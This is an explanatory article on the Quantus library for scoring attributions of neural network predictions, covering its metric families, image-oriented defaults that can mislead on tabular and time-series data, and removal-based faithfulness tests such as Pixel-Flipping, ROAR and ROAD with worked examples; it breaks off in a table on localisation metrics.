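# Quantus and the evaluation of explanations for time-series and tabular models

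## What Quantus is and how it scores an explanation

Quantus is an open-source Python library that measures the quality of explanations of neural network predictions. A user gives it a trained network, some inputs and a set of explanations, and it returns scores that measure, for example, how closely the explanations follow the network's behaviour or how much they change when the input changes slightly. Its developers had mainly image classifiers in mind. Much of the code also accepts time series or rows of a table, but a score that makes sense for images may not mean the same thing for these other kinds of data.

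### Attributions, and why they are hard to grade

Quantus mostly scores attributions, which give each value in an input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. If a classifier computes a score f_y(x) for a class y from an input x = (x₁, …, x_d), the attribution is a list (a₁, …, a_d) of the same length. A positive aᵢ counts as evidence for the class, a negative aᵢ counts as evidence against it, and the size of aᵢ gives the strength of that evidence. An explainer is a method that produces such a list. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

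An attribution for an image classifier gives every pixel a number, and people usually view these numbers as a heat map laid over the image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an online article about the settings behind such maps, shows one for a photograph that a network labels "goldfinch". The map highlights the green background, although most people would expect it to highlight the bird.

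An attribution for a table row works the same way but has fewer numbers. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a Titanic passenger survived, and the estimate for one woman is high. An attribution might assign +0.40 to her sex, +0.10 to her fare, −0.05 to the number of siblings she had aboard and −0.30 to her age. According to this attribution, her sex raised the estimate the most and her age lowered it the most.

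The goldfinch map may highlight the foliage because the explainer failed and pointed at pixels that the network ignored, or because the network does recognise goldfinches partly by the foliage behind them, which is the kind of fault that people want explanations to expose. We can't tell which from the heat map alone, and we can't check the map against a label, as we would a classifier's answer, because nobody has labels for which pixels a network used.

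Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) introduced the library in *Quantus*. They start from this missing answer and add that the field has no accepted definition of a correct explanation, or even of the properties one should have. Many researchers therefore judge heat maps by eye, which favours maps that highlight what a person would have looked at, whether or not the network relied on it. In numerical comparisons, each research group chose its own settings and preprocessing, and the results sometimes contradicted each other. The library collects the tests that researchers have proposed and runs them through one interface. Because the right answer is missing, nearly all of these tests check for a property that a good attribution ought to have.

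### The library and its six families of metrics

The Quantus paper has eight authors, who worked at TU Berlin, the Fraunhofer Heinrich-Hertz-Institute, the University of Potsdam and BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute for machine learning and data. They opened the code repository in March 2021, submitted the paper in February 2022 and published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in January 2023.

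Hedström and colleagues counted the evaluation metrics in four libraries to show the gap they meant to fill. Captum, a widely used collection of explainers for PyTorch, had two, as did AIX360, an explainability toolkit. TorchRay had one, and Quantus had 27. The count excludes packages with no evaluation metrics, such as Alibi and iNNvestigate. It favours Quantus, which was built for evaluation, over libraries built to produce explanations, so it does not rank their quality, but it does show how little ready-made evaluation code existed.

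Quantus sorts its metrics into six families. The table shows how many metrics each family had in the 2023 paper and how many are now listed on the project's Python Package Index page, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*.

| Family | What it tests | 2023 | Now | Current metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether features with high attributions really affect the model's output more | 9 | 12 | Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate, Monotonicity (Arya), Monotonicity (Nguyen), Pixel-Flipping, Region Perturbation, Selectivity, Sensitivity-N, IROF, Infidelity, ROAD, Sufficiency |
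| Robustness | Whether the attribution stays stable when the input changes slightly | 4 | 8 | Local Lipschitz Estimate, Max-Sensitivity, Avg-Sensitivity, Continuity, Consistency, Relative Input Stability, Relative Representation Stability, Relative Output Stability |
| Localisation | Whether the attribution falls inside a region that ought to matter | 6 | 7 | Pointing Game, Attribution Localisation, Top-K Intersection, Relevance Rank Accuracy, Relevance Mass Accuracy, AUC, Focus |
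| Complexity | Whether the attribution concentrates on few features | 3 | 3 | Sparseness, Complexity, Effective Complexity |
| Randomisation | Whether the attribution changes when someone scrambles the model or switches the class | 2 | 4 | MPRT, Smooth MPRT, Efficient MPRT, Random Logit |
| Axiomatic | Whether the attribution obeys stated mathematical rules | 3 | 3 | Completeness, Non-Sensitivity, Input Invariance |

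The current list comes to 37. A 2026 survey of evaluation libraries for time series counts 36, apparently because its list omits Completeness.

Version 0.6.0 was still the newest release in October 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* dates it to about July 2025, more than a year after version 0.5.3. The release mainly makes the library faster. Five faithfulness metrics now process inputs in batches, and the project reports speedups of up to twelvefold. The developers compared the new code with the old over 30 random runs per sample. Deterministic metrics had to match numerically, and for metrics with a random element, statistical tests showed strong agreement in more than 90% of cases. Changes like this are a good reason to note which version was run, as the project asks users to do.

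The Quantus repository is moderately sized. In February 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded 580 stars, 75 forks, 52 open issues and 1,108 commits by 21 people. There has been one release since then, so the library looks maintained but slow-moving. Anyone who needs new behaviour for a new kind of data will probably have to write it themselves.

### One call, step by step

The standard demonstration, in Quantus' *Getting Started* guide, uses MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and LeNet, a small image-recognition network. The user first creates a metric object and fixes the metric's own settings, then calls that object on a model and data. The call for Pixel-Flipping, one of the oldest faithfulness metrics, takes these main arguments:

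- `model`, a trained PyTorch or TensorFlow network
- `x_batch`, the inputs, in the demonstration 24 digit images
- `y_batch`, the class label for each input
- `a_batch`, the attributions, if the user has already computed them
- `s_batch`, optional segmentation masks, which mark a region of each input

The user can pass an explanation function instead of precomputed attributions, and the library then computes the attributions itself. Robustness metrics require this function even when the user supplies attributions, because they compare the explanation of the input with the explanation of an altered copy.

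Before scoring, the library prepares the attributions. If they lack the input's channel dimension (for example, the red, green and blue layers of a colour picture), it adds one. It normalises them if the metric is set to do so, then optionally replaces each number with its absolute value.

Quantus normalises attributions because explainers produce numbers on different scales. *Helper Functions*, a reference page from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), explains that many metrics need attributions in a fixed range or assume that they are comparable. By default, Quantus scales each attribution by its maximum. The developers replaced an earlier default in version 0.3.0 because it treated positive and negative values differently. Scaling preserves the order of the features but discards the original units, so normalisation is off by default for Infidelity, which compares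 the attribution with the actual size of a change in the output.

Taking absolute values can change a result far more. For the Titanic passenger above, the signed order from highest to lowest is sex, fare, siblings, age, and the order by absolute value is sex, age, fare, siblings. Pixel-Flipping removes features in that order, so age moves from last to second. Her age was evidence against survival, so removing it early should raise the network's estimate, and the same attribution then scores worse because Pixel-Flipping gives better scores when the estimate falls early. Pixel-Flipping keeps signs by default, but the short code example in the 2023 paper turns absolute values on, so two people who each copied an official example could get different results.

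Pixel-Flipping then sorts the features by attribution, overwrites the highest one, runs the network again and records its output for the class in question. It repeats this through the rest of the input, one feature at a time unless the user sets a larger step. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the default step produces 784 altered copies. Pixel-Flipping is a removal test because it replaces input values in an order set by the attribution and tracks the output. Other families of metrics run quite different loops, and some, such as the complexity metrics, can work from the attribution alone.

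A Quantus metric returns a list with one entry per input. For Pixel-Flipping, each entry is the whole curve of recorded outputs or, if the user prefers, the area under it. The function `quantus.evaluate` runs several metrics on several explainers and by default averages each result over the inputs. Higher scores are generally better in the faithfulness family, but lower is better for Pixel-Flipping because a good attribution makes the output collapse early. Some metrics use the network's probabilities by default, and others use its raw outputs. Scores from different metrics are therefore not directly comparable, even within one family.

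### The parts that assume an image

Several defaults in this sequence assume the input is an image, although no step strictly requires one. The most consequential is the baseline, which is Quantus's term for the number a metric writes over a feature to "remove" it. For Pixel-Flipping, the default baseline is `"black"`, and the named alternatives are `"white"`, `"mean"`, `"uniform"` and `"random"`.

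The value "black" has an obvious meaning in a photograph, but in a heartbeat recording or a column of ages it could mean either zero or the lowest value present. The Quantus documentation of the helper functions describes "black", "white" and "mean" as values that the code calculates from the input array, which rules out a fixed zero, but it does not give the formula. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022), a paper on choosing such values for one explainer, describes the usual convention, in which "black" fills the input with the minimum of the current input, "white" fills it with the maximum, and zeros are a separate option. Calculating "black" and "white" from the array, as Quantus does, fits that convention, so "black" is much more likely to mean the lowest value.

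The distinction hardly matters for an MNIST digit, because the background is both zero and the lowest value in the image, and overwriting a stroke with it erases the stroke. In a signal that swings between −2 and 3 around an average of zero, the lowest value is the deepest trough, so a removal test that uses the minimum inserts an extreme event instead of blanking out that moment. In the Titanic row, if the passenger had no siblings aboard, the lowest number is the 0 for her sibling count. Replacing her age with that 0 makes her a newborn, so the recorded change in output mixes the effect of removing her real age with the effect of adding a very unusual one.

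Quantus infers from an array's shape whether the channels come before or after the other dimensions, which are height and width for an image and time for a time series. For a time series, the rule assumes that there are fewer channels than time steps. This is true of an electrocardiogram with 12 leads and 1,000 time steps, but not of a recording with 64 sensors and 50 time steps, where the library would treat the sensors as time steps and the time steps as channels. If the two numbers are equal, it raises an error. Users can avoid both problems by stating the layout in the `channel_first` argument. The wrong inference is more dangerous than the error because it doesn't stop the run.

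The demonstration code also sums each attribution across channels before scoring it. MNIST has only one channel, so the sum changes nothing. For a colour photograph, the sum loses little that matters, because few people care whether the red or the green part of a pixel was important. Someone who copied that line for an electrocardiogram would lose track of which lead the network relied on.

Segmentation masks also come from image work, where many datasets include outlines of the objects in each picture. A localisation metric can use such an outline as a reference mask, which marks the input values that ought to matter. Time series and tables rarely come with anything similar. The argument accepts a mask for them, but someone has to make it first and justify which values it marks.

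Quantus's built-in functions for altering an input also reflect its origin in image data. The documentation lists rotation and translation functions that assume images, and noise functions that would run on any data but have small default amounts (a standard deviation of 0.01 for Gaussian noise and a range of ±0.02 for uniform noise). These are small, sensible changes to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, but they barely alter a fare of 80 pounds, and in a 0/1 column they produce values, such as 1.02, that no real row contains.

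A newcomer gets little warning of this from the documentation, which uses the same MNIST and LeNet example even for metrics that also accept tables and time series. The developers did add a tutorial on the Titanic data and one on time series in version 0.3.0, and automated tests for tabular data in version 0.3.4.

### Declared data types

Since version 0.4.2, each Quantus metric has included a list of the data types its code supports, chosen from image, tabular, text and time-series.

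The Quantus documentation lists Pixel-Flipping for image, tabular and time-series data, despite the metric's name. The algorithm needs only a set of features that it can sort and overwrite one by one, so the features can be pixels, time steps or table columns.

Quantus lists images as the only supported data type for Infidelity. This metric changes the input and compares the change in output that the attribution predicts with the actual change in the network's output. The comparison doesn't depend on the input being an image, and the original code could also use random noise. But the Quantus version alters square patches by default, which requires an input with a height and a width. According to the Quantus documentation, this is why the metric is restricted to images, and other data might require changes to the code.

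Selectivity is also listed as supporting only images. It works like Pixel-Flipping, but at each step it blacks out the most relevant patch (8 by 8 pixels by default) instead of overwriting single values. According to the Quantus documentation, the limit comes from the metric's original definition, which alters inputs in a way that suits only images.

Five other faithfulness metrics fit the same pattern.

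| Metric | Declared data types | What the method works on |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | image, tabular, time series | Single features in order of attribution |
| Faithfulness Correlation | image, tabular, time series | Random subsets of features |
| Faithfulness Estimate | image, tabular, time series | Features in steps, one at a time by default |
| Sensitivity-N | image, tabular, time series | Random subsets of varying size |
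| Sufficiency | image, tabular, time series | Distances between the attributions of different inputs |
| Infidelity | image | Square patches |
| Selectivity | image | Square patches |
| IROF | image | Regions found by an image-segmentation algorithm |

Quantus declares a metric only for images if it needs neighbouring pixels in two dimensions, and for a wider range of data types if it handles features one by one or as an unordered set. For example, the Quantus documentation restricts IROF to images because the metric first divides the picture into patches of similar colour.

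A declared data type means that a metric will run on that kind of data, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose. It doesn't guarantee that the defaults suit the data or that the score can be interpreted in the usual way. For example, the Quantus documentation lists tables among the data types for Faithfulness Correlation, but by default the metric replaces 224 randomly chosen features at a time. Many image-recognition networks take pictures 224 pixels wide, but a passenger record might have only ten columns. A user will notice that mismatch quickly. The problem with the "black" default is harder to notice because the metric still runs to the end and returns a plausible number. Faithfulness Correlation shares this default with Pixel-Flipping, Sensitivity-N, and Quantus' version of Faithfulness Estimate.

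The opposite mistake is to conclude from Infidelity's image-only label that its underlying idea fails on time series. The current code alters squares, but someone could alter stretches of time instead and have a reasonable test.

### Replaceable functions and the authors' own caution

Hedström and colleagues hold that there is "no one-size-fits-all metric for all tasks" and that an evaluation has to fit its application, data, model and audience. Quantus therefore lets users replace its default functions for altering inputs, normalising attributions or comparing two explanations, provided that the replacement takes the same arguments and returns the same type.

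The replacement value often doesn't require even that, since the setting accepts a number or an array as well as a name. With the Titanic data, an array of column averages would at least stop the sibling count from overwriting the age. For a time series, the user could write a function that fills a gap from the values on either side. Neither choice is always right. The network still treats an average age of 30 as a specific age, and a smooth line through a gap may preserve part of the pattern the test was supposed to remove.

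The authors also warn that results can depend heavily on settings. In one of the paper's demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changing the replacement value changed the ranking of explainers. The library prints a warning about influential settings whenever someone creates a metric, unless the user turns the warnings off. On the project page, the developers add that the researchers who invented the metrics have not verified these implementations, which may differ from the originals. They also caution that a metric may measure something other than the quality its inventor had in mind, and give the example of entropy used as a stand-in for the complexity of an explanation.

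Quantus can be used well beyond images because its parts are exchangeable, but the user has to choose the replacement function, which is the hardest decision. The library accepts any function of the right form. To know whether the resulting score still measures faithfulness, the user has to know what a missing value would look like in that particular data and how the network behaves when given one.

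## Faithfulness metrics: changing the input and watching the model

If an attribution gives a feature a high score, changing that feature should change the network's output a lot. Faithfulness metrics test whether it does. Most of the twelve in Quantus overwrite part of the input, run the network again and compare the change in output with the attribution.

### A removal test by hand

A removal test such as Pixel-Flipping overwrites features in order from highest to lowest attribution and records the model's output after each step. The usual score is the mean of these outputs or the area under their curve.

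Suppose a model computes f = 3a + 2b + c + 0d. All four inputs are 1, so the output is 6, and an input is removed by setting it to 0. A correct attribution ranks the inputs a, b, c, d. Removing them in that order lowers the output to 3, then 1, then 0, and removing d changes nothing.

| Order of removal | Output after each step | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (correct) | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| d, c, b, a (reversed) | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 3.5 |
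| Average over all possible orders | 4.5, 3, 1.5, 0 | 2.25 |

A lower mean is better. The last row is what a random ranking would score on average.

Researchers call this order "most relevant first" (MoRF) or "most influential first" (MIF), and the test that uses it is also called deletion. They also run the test in the opposite order, "least relevant first" (LeRF) or "least influential first" (LIF). A good attribution then keeps the output high for as long as possible, so a higher mean is better. Insertion starts from a fully overwritten input and restores the features, most important first. With the correct ranking, insertion gives outputs of 3, 5, 6 and 6.

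All of these scores depend on the replacement value. Quantus's default, "black", is probably the lowest value in the input. In this example every feature is 1, so the lowest value is also 1. Overwriting would change nothing, and every ranking would score 6.

### Variants that use the size of the attributions

Pixel-Flipping uses only the order of the attributions, so it gives (10, 2, 1, 0) the same score as (3, 2, 1, 0), even though the 10 is far too large. Most of the other metrics compare sizes or ranks more directly. In the formulas below, a(S) is the sum of the attributions in a set S of features, and Δ(S) = f(x) − f(x_S) is the drop in output from overwriting those features.

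| Metric | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | Correlation between aᵢ and Δ({i}) over the features i | Higher |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Correlation between a(S) and Δ(S) over random sets S of one fixed size | Higher |
| Sensitivity-N | The same correlation for each set size n, from 1 to about 80% of the features | Higher |
| Monotonicity (Arya) | 1 if f(x⁽⁰⁾) ≤ f(x⁽¹⁾) ≤ … ≤ f(x⁽ᵈ⁾), otherwise 0 | Higher |
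| Monotonicity (Nguyen) | Rank correlation between abs(aᵢ) and the mean of (f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = u))² over random values u | Higher |
| Infidelity | Mean of (I·a − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² over random changes I | Lower |
| Sufficiency | Share of inputs x′ with the same predicted label as x, among those whose attributions lie within a distance τ of x's | Higher |

Sensitivity-N is named after a condition, given in the Quantus documentation, that the attributions for every set of n features must add up to exactly the change in output caused by removing that set. The metric reports the Pearson correlation between these sums and the output changes, which is a weaker requirement. If the attributions meet the condition, doubling them all breaks the equality but leaves the correlation at 1.

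Faithfulness Estimate uses a rank correlation by default. The Quantus documentation describes the metric as a comparison with drops in probability, but by default it uses the network's raw outputs, so users who want probabilities have to change that setting.

In Arya's version of Monotonicity, x⁽⁰⁾ is the fully overwritten input, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the same input with the k lowest-attribution features restored. The output should never fall as more features are restored. Nguyen's version replaces one feature at a time with random values and compares the size of the effect with that of the attribution.

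Infidelity subtracts a perturbation I from the input and compares the resulting change in output with I·a, the change that the attribution a predicts. It squares the difference, so it penalises an attribution on the wrong scale.

Sufficiency measures how often inputs with the same explanation get the same label. In the Quantus documentation's example, the explanation amounts to "contains zebra", so the metric compares the labels of images that contain a zebra. Two explanations count as the same if the distance between them is below a threshold, 0.6 by default. The metric removes nothing from the input, so there is no replacement value to choose, but its score depends on which other inputs are in the batch.

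For the four-input model, which attributions count as good depends on which of these definitions is used. Here, Faithfulness Correlation uses all pairs of features, and Infidelity removes one feature at a time.

| Attribution of a, b, c, d | Pixel-Flipping | Faithfulness Correlation | Monotonicity (Arya) | Monotonicity (Nguyen) | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (correct) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
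| 6, 4, 2, 0 (doubled) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10, 2, 1, 0 (one too large) | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 12.25 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 (reversed) | 3.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 5 |

Infidelity scores the reversed attribution better than the one with a single exaggerated number, and Pixel-Flipping ranks them the other way around. All four attributions pass Arya's Monotonicity, because restoring features in any order never lowers this model's output. The replacement value suits this model perfectly, so the metrics disagree only because their definitions differ.

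### Operations made for pictures

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured a correlation of 0.89 between directly adjacent pixels and 0.82 between diagonal ones in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Overwriting one pixel therefore removes very little information, because the pixels around it carry nearly the same information. Four Quantus metrics use an image's two-dimensional layout to deal with this.

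Region Perturbation overwrites square patches with "black", starting with the patch that has the highest attribution. By default, each patch is 8 by 8 pixels and the metric stops after 100 patches, or about 13% of the 784 in a 224 by 224 pixel image. A square is a crude but reasonable unit in a photograph because it often covers a recognisable part of one object, such as an eye or a wheel.

Quantus declares images as the only data type for Region Perturbation, and its documentation restricts the metric to image data because the original definition relies on image patches. Some people count the metric among those compatible with time series, and a patch could in principle be a stretch of time. But a version for time series would be a new metric, and anyone proposing it would have to justify its design choices.

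Selectivity works the same way, but it has no setting for the number of patches and no option to reverse or randomise the order.

IROF (Iterative Removal of Features) replaces superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar colour. Their edges tend to follow the edges of objects, so replacing one can remove a bird's wing, while replacing a square might remove half the wing and some sky. According to the Quantus documentation, users can draw the superpixels with either of two image-segmentation algorithms, SLIC or Felzenszwalb. IROF ranks the superpixels by average attribution, fills them with the mean value and reports the area over the curve, so a higher score is better.

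ROAD (Remove and Debias) fills in single pixels from their eight neighbours:

x(i, j) = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, before noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD sets up one equation for each and solves them together, which produces a smooth, slightly grainy patch. This works because pixels resemble their neighbours, but the columns of a table generally don't. The Quantus documentation lists ROAD for images only. Its default noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a tenth of what Rong and colleagues used, so scores from the library may not match those in the paper.

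### The off-distribution objection

Half-erased photographs are off-distribution for a network trained on complete ones. When the output collapses on them, the cause may be the lost information or the picture's unfamiliar appearance, and a removal test can't distinguish between the two.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on such images, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, even though the original network failed to do so.

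The same problem can make a bad attribution look good. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the useless features at the top of this ranking without retraining the model, but when they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

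The network's training affects how serious the problem is. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compares two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture. The one trained on heavily altered images still recognised pictures with large areas of constant colour, while the standard one did not. A person could not have predicted this difference by looking at these pictures.

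### ROAR: retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to retrain the network on altered images before measuring its accuracy, a procedure they named ROAR (Remove and Retrain). For each explainer, they:

- computed an attribution for every training and test image
- replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average value of each colour channel
- trained new networks from scratch on the altered training images and tested them on the altered test images

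If an attribution is good, removing the inputs it ranks as most important should sharply reduce accuracy, even after the model is retrained. The study tested 18 explainers on ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food-101, which required 540 altered datasets. The researchers averaged every result over five training runs.

Three popular explainers, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did no better than a random ranking at any removal level. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions of 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions over such copies. The reverse design, which kept the most important pixels and removed the rest, hardly separated the explainers.

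Retraining removes much of the off-distribution problem, but it also changes the network under test. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects that the retrained network is a surrogate, so conclusions about it may not hold for the original. Suppose a network recognises goldfinches by the foliage behind them, and an attribution correctly marks the foliage. Once the foliage is removed, a retrained network can learn to recognise the bird instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the correct attribution a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may stay level until every redundant copy of a feature is gone, so they tested several removal levels.

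Another problem is that an attribution explains one prediction, while ROAR, as *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out, measures which features matter for a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still ranks ROAR among the more defensible criteria because it controls for the change in distribution, but says that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. Quantus, which scores a network that the user has already trained, doesn't include ROAR.

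### ROAD: making the removed pixels harder to spot

Rong and colleagues found another fault in ROAR. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole on that side, and a retrained network can read the answer from the hole's position. Accuracy therefore stays high, and ROAR gives the good attribution a bad score.

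They described the leak with mutual information, I(·;·), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask of removed pixels, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. A fair test would measure only I(x′; C | M), the information in the remaining pixel values. I(M; C) is the information about C in the mask's shape. The subtracted term can cancel I(M; C), but it is zero when the altered image shows exactly which pixels are missing, as happens with a constant fill.

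The leak was large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a network given only the black-and-white masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% when given full images. A small detector network could also identify nearly every pixel that had received a constant value.

ROAD fills in removed pixels using their neighbours, which makes them much harder to detect. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers on CIFAR-10 under different test designs and computed the rank correlation between the results, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

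| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a constant fill, the order of removal alone could reverse a method's ranking. One version of Integrated Gradients ranked last among four variants when the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least important were removed first. The neighbour fill made the two rankings agree for these variants. Retraining now made so little difference that the researchers dropped it, which cut the time to evaluate one explainer from 3,903 seconds to 33. They reported similar results on the larger Food-101 images, for which they trained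 more than 1,000 networks.

A correlation of about 0.6 still leaves plenty of disagreement, and all eight explainers were variants of two basic methods. Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness, as later work on ROAD showed.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before scoring them. The blur used neither the network nor the image, so it could not add information about how the network worked. Yet across 81 comparisons, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 and the ROAD score in 78. Max-pooling, another kind of smoothing, improved them in 74 and 76 respectively.

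The likely cause is that both tests favour compact masks. In one experiment, Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle, though neither mask used any information about the network. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in the original ROAR study, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

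*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines retraining with a limit on removal. It fine-tunes a copy of the network once, on inputs with up to a fraction β of the features missing at random. The training masks don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak an explainer's choices, and the same copy can be used for every comparison. The test then removes random samples of the features with high attributions, never more than a fraction β of all features. With 1,000 features and β = 0.1, it removes at most 100 at a time, and the copy has been fine-tuned on inputs missing that many.

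To check the method, the F-Fidelity paper damaged a good explainer by increasing amounts, so the correct ranking of the resulting explainers was known. On images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics did. It still scores a fine-tuned copy of the model, so part of the objection to ROAR's surrogate also applies to F-Fidelity.

### Scoring both removal orders together

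Blücher and colleagues kept the original network and changed the summary score. They built 40 versions of the removal test by combining five ways to fill in missing regions, four patch counts and two networks. The fills ranged from a constant average colour to realistic content generated by a diffusion model. They then ranked several common explainers on 100 ImageNet pictures.

The 40 versions of the test produced 17 different rankings when the most influential features were removed first and 23 when the least influential were removed first. When the researchers filled the gaps with pieces of training images, Integrated Gradients beat two other methods in one order and lost to both in the other. Filling the gaps with the diffusion model reversed these results. Anyone promoting a particular explainer could have found a version of the test that favoured it.

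Much of the disagreement comes from the score of a random ranking, R. With a harsh fill, even random removal destroys the output quickly. R is then close to zero, and a good attribution has little room to do better by removing the most influential features first. With a gentle fill, R is high, and the test that starts with the least influential features has little room. The researchers therefore measured the improvement over random in each order and added the two:

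SRG = (R − MIF) + (LIF − R) = LIF − MIF

The sum of the two gains is called the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). In the four-input example, the random score R is 2.25, so each gain is 1.25 and the SRG is 2.5. R cancels out of the sum, so the SRG can also be computed directly as 3.5 − 1.0. A random ranking has an SRG of zero on average, whatever fill is used.

The 40 versions produced only seven different rankings with SRG, and these differed only in how they ordered neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. For one explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance across the 40 versions was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the two separate orders.

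Quantus has no metric by this name, but users can run Region Perturbation in both orders and subtract the results. *What Helps---and What Hurts*, a 2026 paper on image-recognition transformers, reports different winners for the two orders on ImageNet. Its own explainer narrowly loses to its closest rival when the most important patches go first (0.165 against 0.161, where lower is better). It wins in the opposite order (0.548 against 0.530, where higher is better) and on the combined score (0.382 against 0.369).

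### No neutral replacement value

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more explainers and replacement values than Blücher and colleagues had. They found that SRG did not entirely remove the dependence on the replacement value, and they traced part of the problem to very simple models.

In a linear model, f = w·x + b, setting feature i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, which is what Integrated Gradients computes when it starts from a zero input. Adding random noise to the feature instead changes the output in proportion to wᵢ, which is the plain gradient. Picard and colleagues proved that the best-scoring explainers for the two tests differ accordingly. If a were 0.1 in the four-input example, zeroing it would lower the output by only 0.3, while zeroing b would lower it by 2. The same added noise would still affect a's term more than b's. Both tests are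 reasonable, but they measure different things, so choosing a better fill value can't determine which explainer is right.

A comparison on deep networks tested more than 15 explainers on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures with 11 replacement schemes. Deletion rankings changed widely with the scheme. Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from heavily overwritten, off-distribution pictures. Most of the deletion score came from early steps, when the pictures were still fairly close to the network's normal inputs. This counts in favour of deletion, provided that the fill removes information.

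None of the existing schemes both removed information well and kept the pictures familiar. Realistic painting can fail to remove the evidence a network relies on. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, a painting model replaces the removed snow with more snow. When the dog is removed, the model fills the gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky". Picard and colleagues, who describe this case, instead generate an image that brings the network's last internal layer as close to zero as possible, and use it as the fill. This gave a better compromise than the other schemes, but every network needs its own image.

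An explainer can also score highly because someone tuned it to the test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) finds that explainers that directly optimise the insertion score can rank highest while making the network perform internal computations that the original image doesn't support.

Researchers still use these tests, and ROAD has become a common choice for images. *H-Sets* (2026) uses Quantus's implementation of ROAD because deletion and insertion introduce artifacts and ROAR requires computationally intensive retraining. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) applies ROAD to satellite images of burn scars but cautions that it reduces some removal artifacts without eliminating every change in distribution. The ranking of its nine explainers was identical whether the most or the least relevant features were removed first, a much closer agreement than Rong and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

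## The other five metric families

Twenty-five of the 37 metrics in Quantus test something other than faithfulness. Few of them need square patches or superpixels, and most of their formulas accept any list of numbers. Their main carryover from image work is an idea of what a good score looks like.

The Quantus ImageNet tutorial, whose logs date from December 2022, shows scores for most of these metrics. It runs a ResNet-18 classifier on about 20 photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels, and explains most of the predictions with plain gradients.

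### Localisation

Localisation metrics compare an attribution with a reference mask, such as the outline of the dog in a photograph labelled "dog". The more of the attribution falls on the dog, the better the score.

The Pointing Game checks only the pixel with the highest attribution. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) counted a hit if that pixel lay on an object of the right category, and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for each category is hits / (hits + misses), and the final score is the mean over all categories.

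Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed two metrics that use more of the map:

- Relevance Mass Accuracy = sum of the attributions inside the mask / sum of all attributions
- Relevance Rank Accuracy = number of the K highest attributions that lie inside the mask / K, where K is the number of pixels in the mask

Suppose a picture has six pixels and the dog covers three of them.

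| On the dog | On the background | Pointing Game | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
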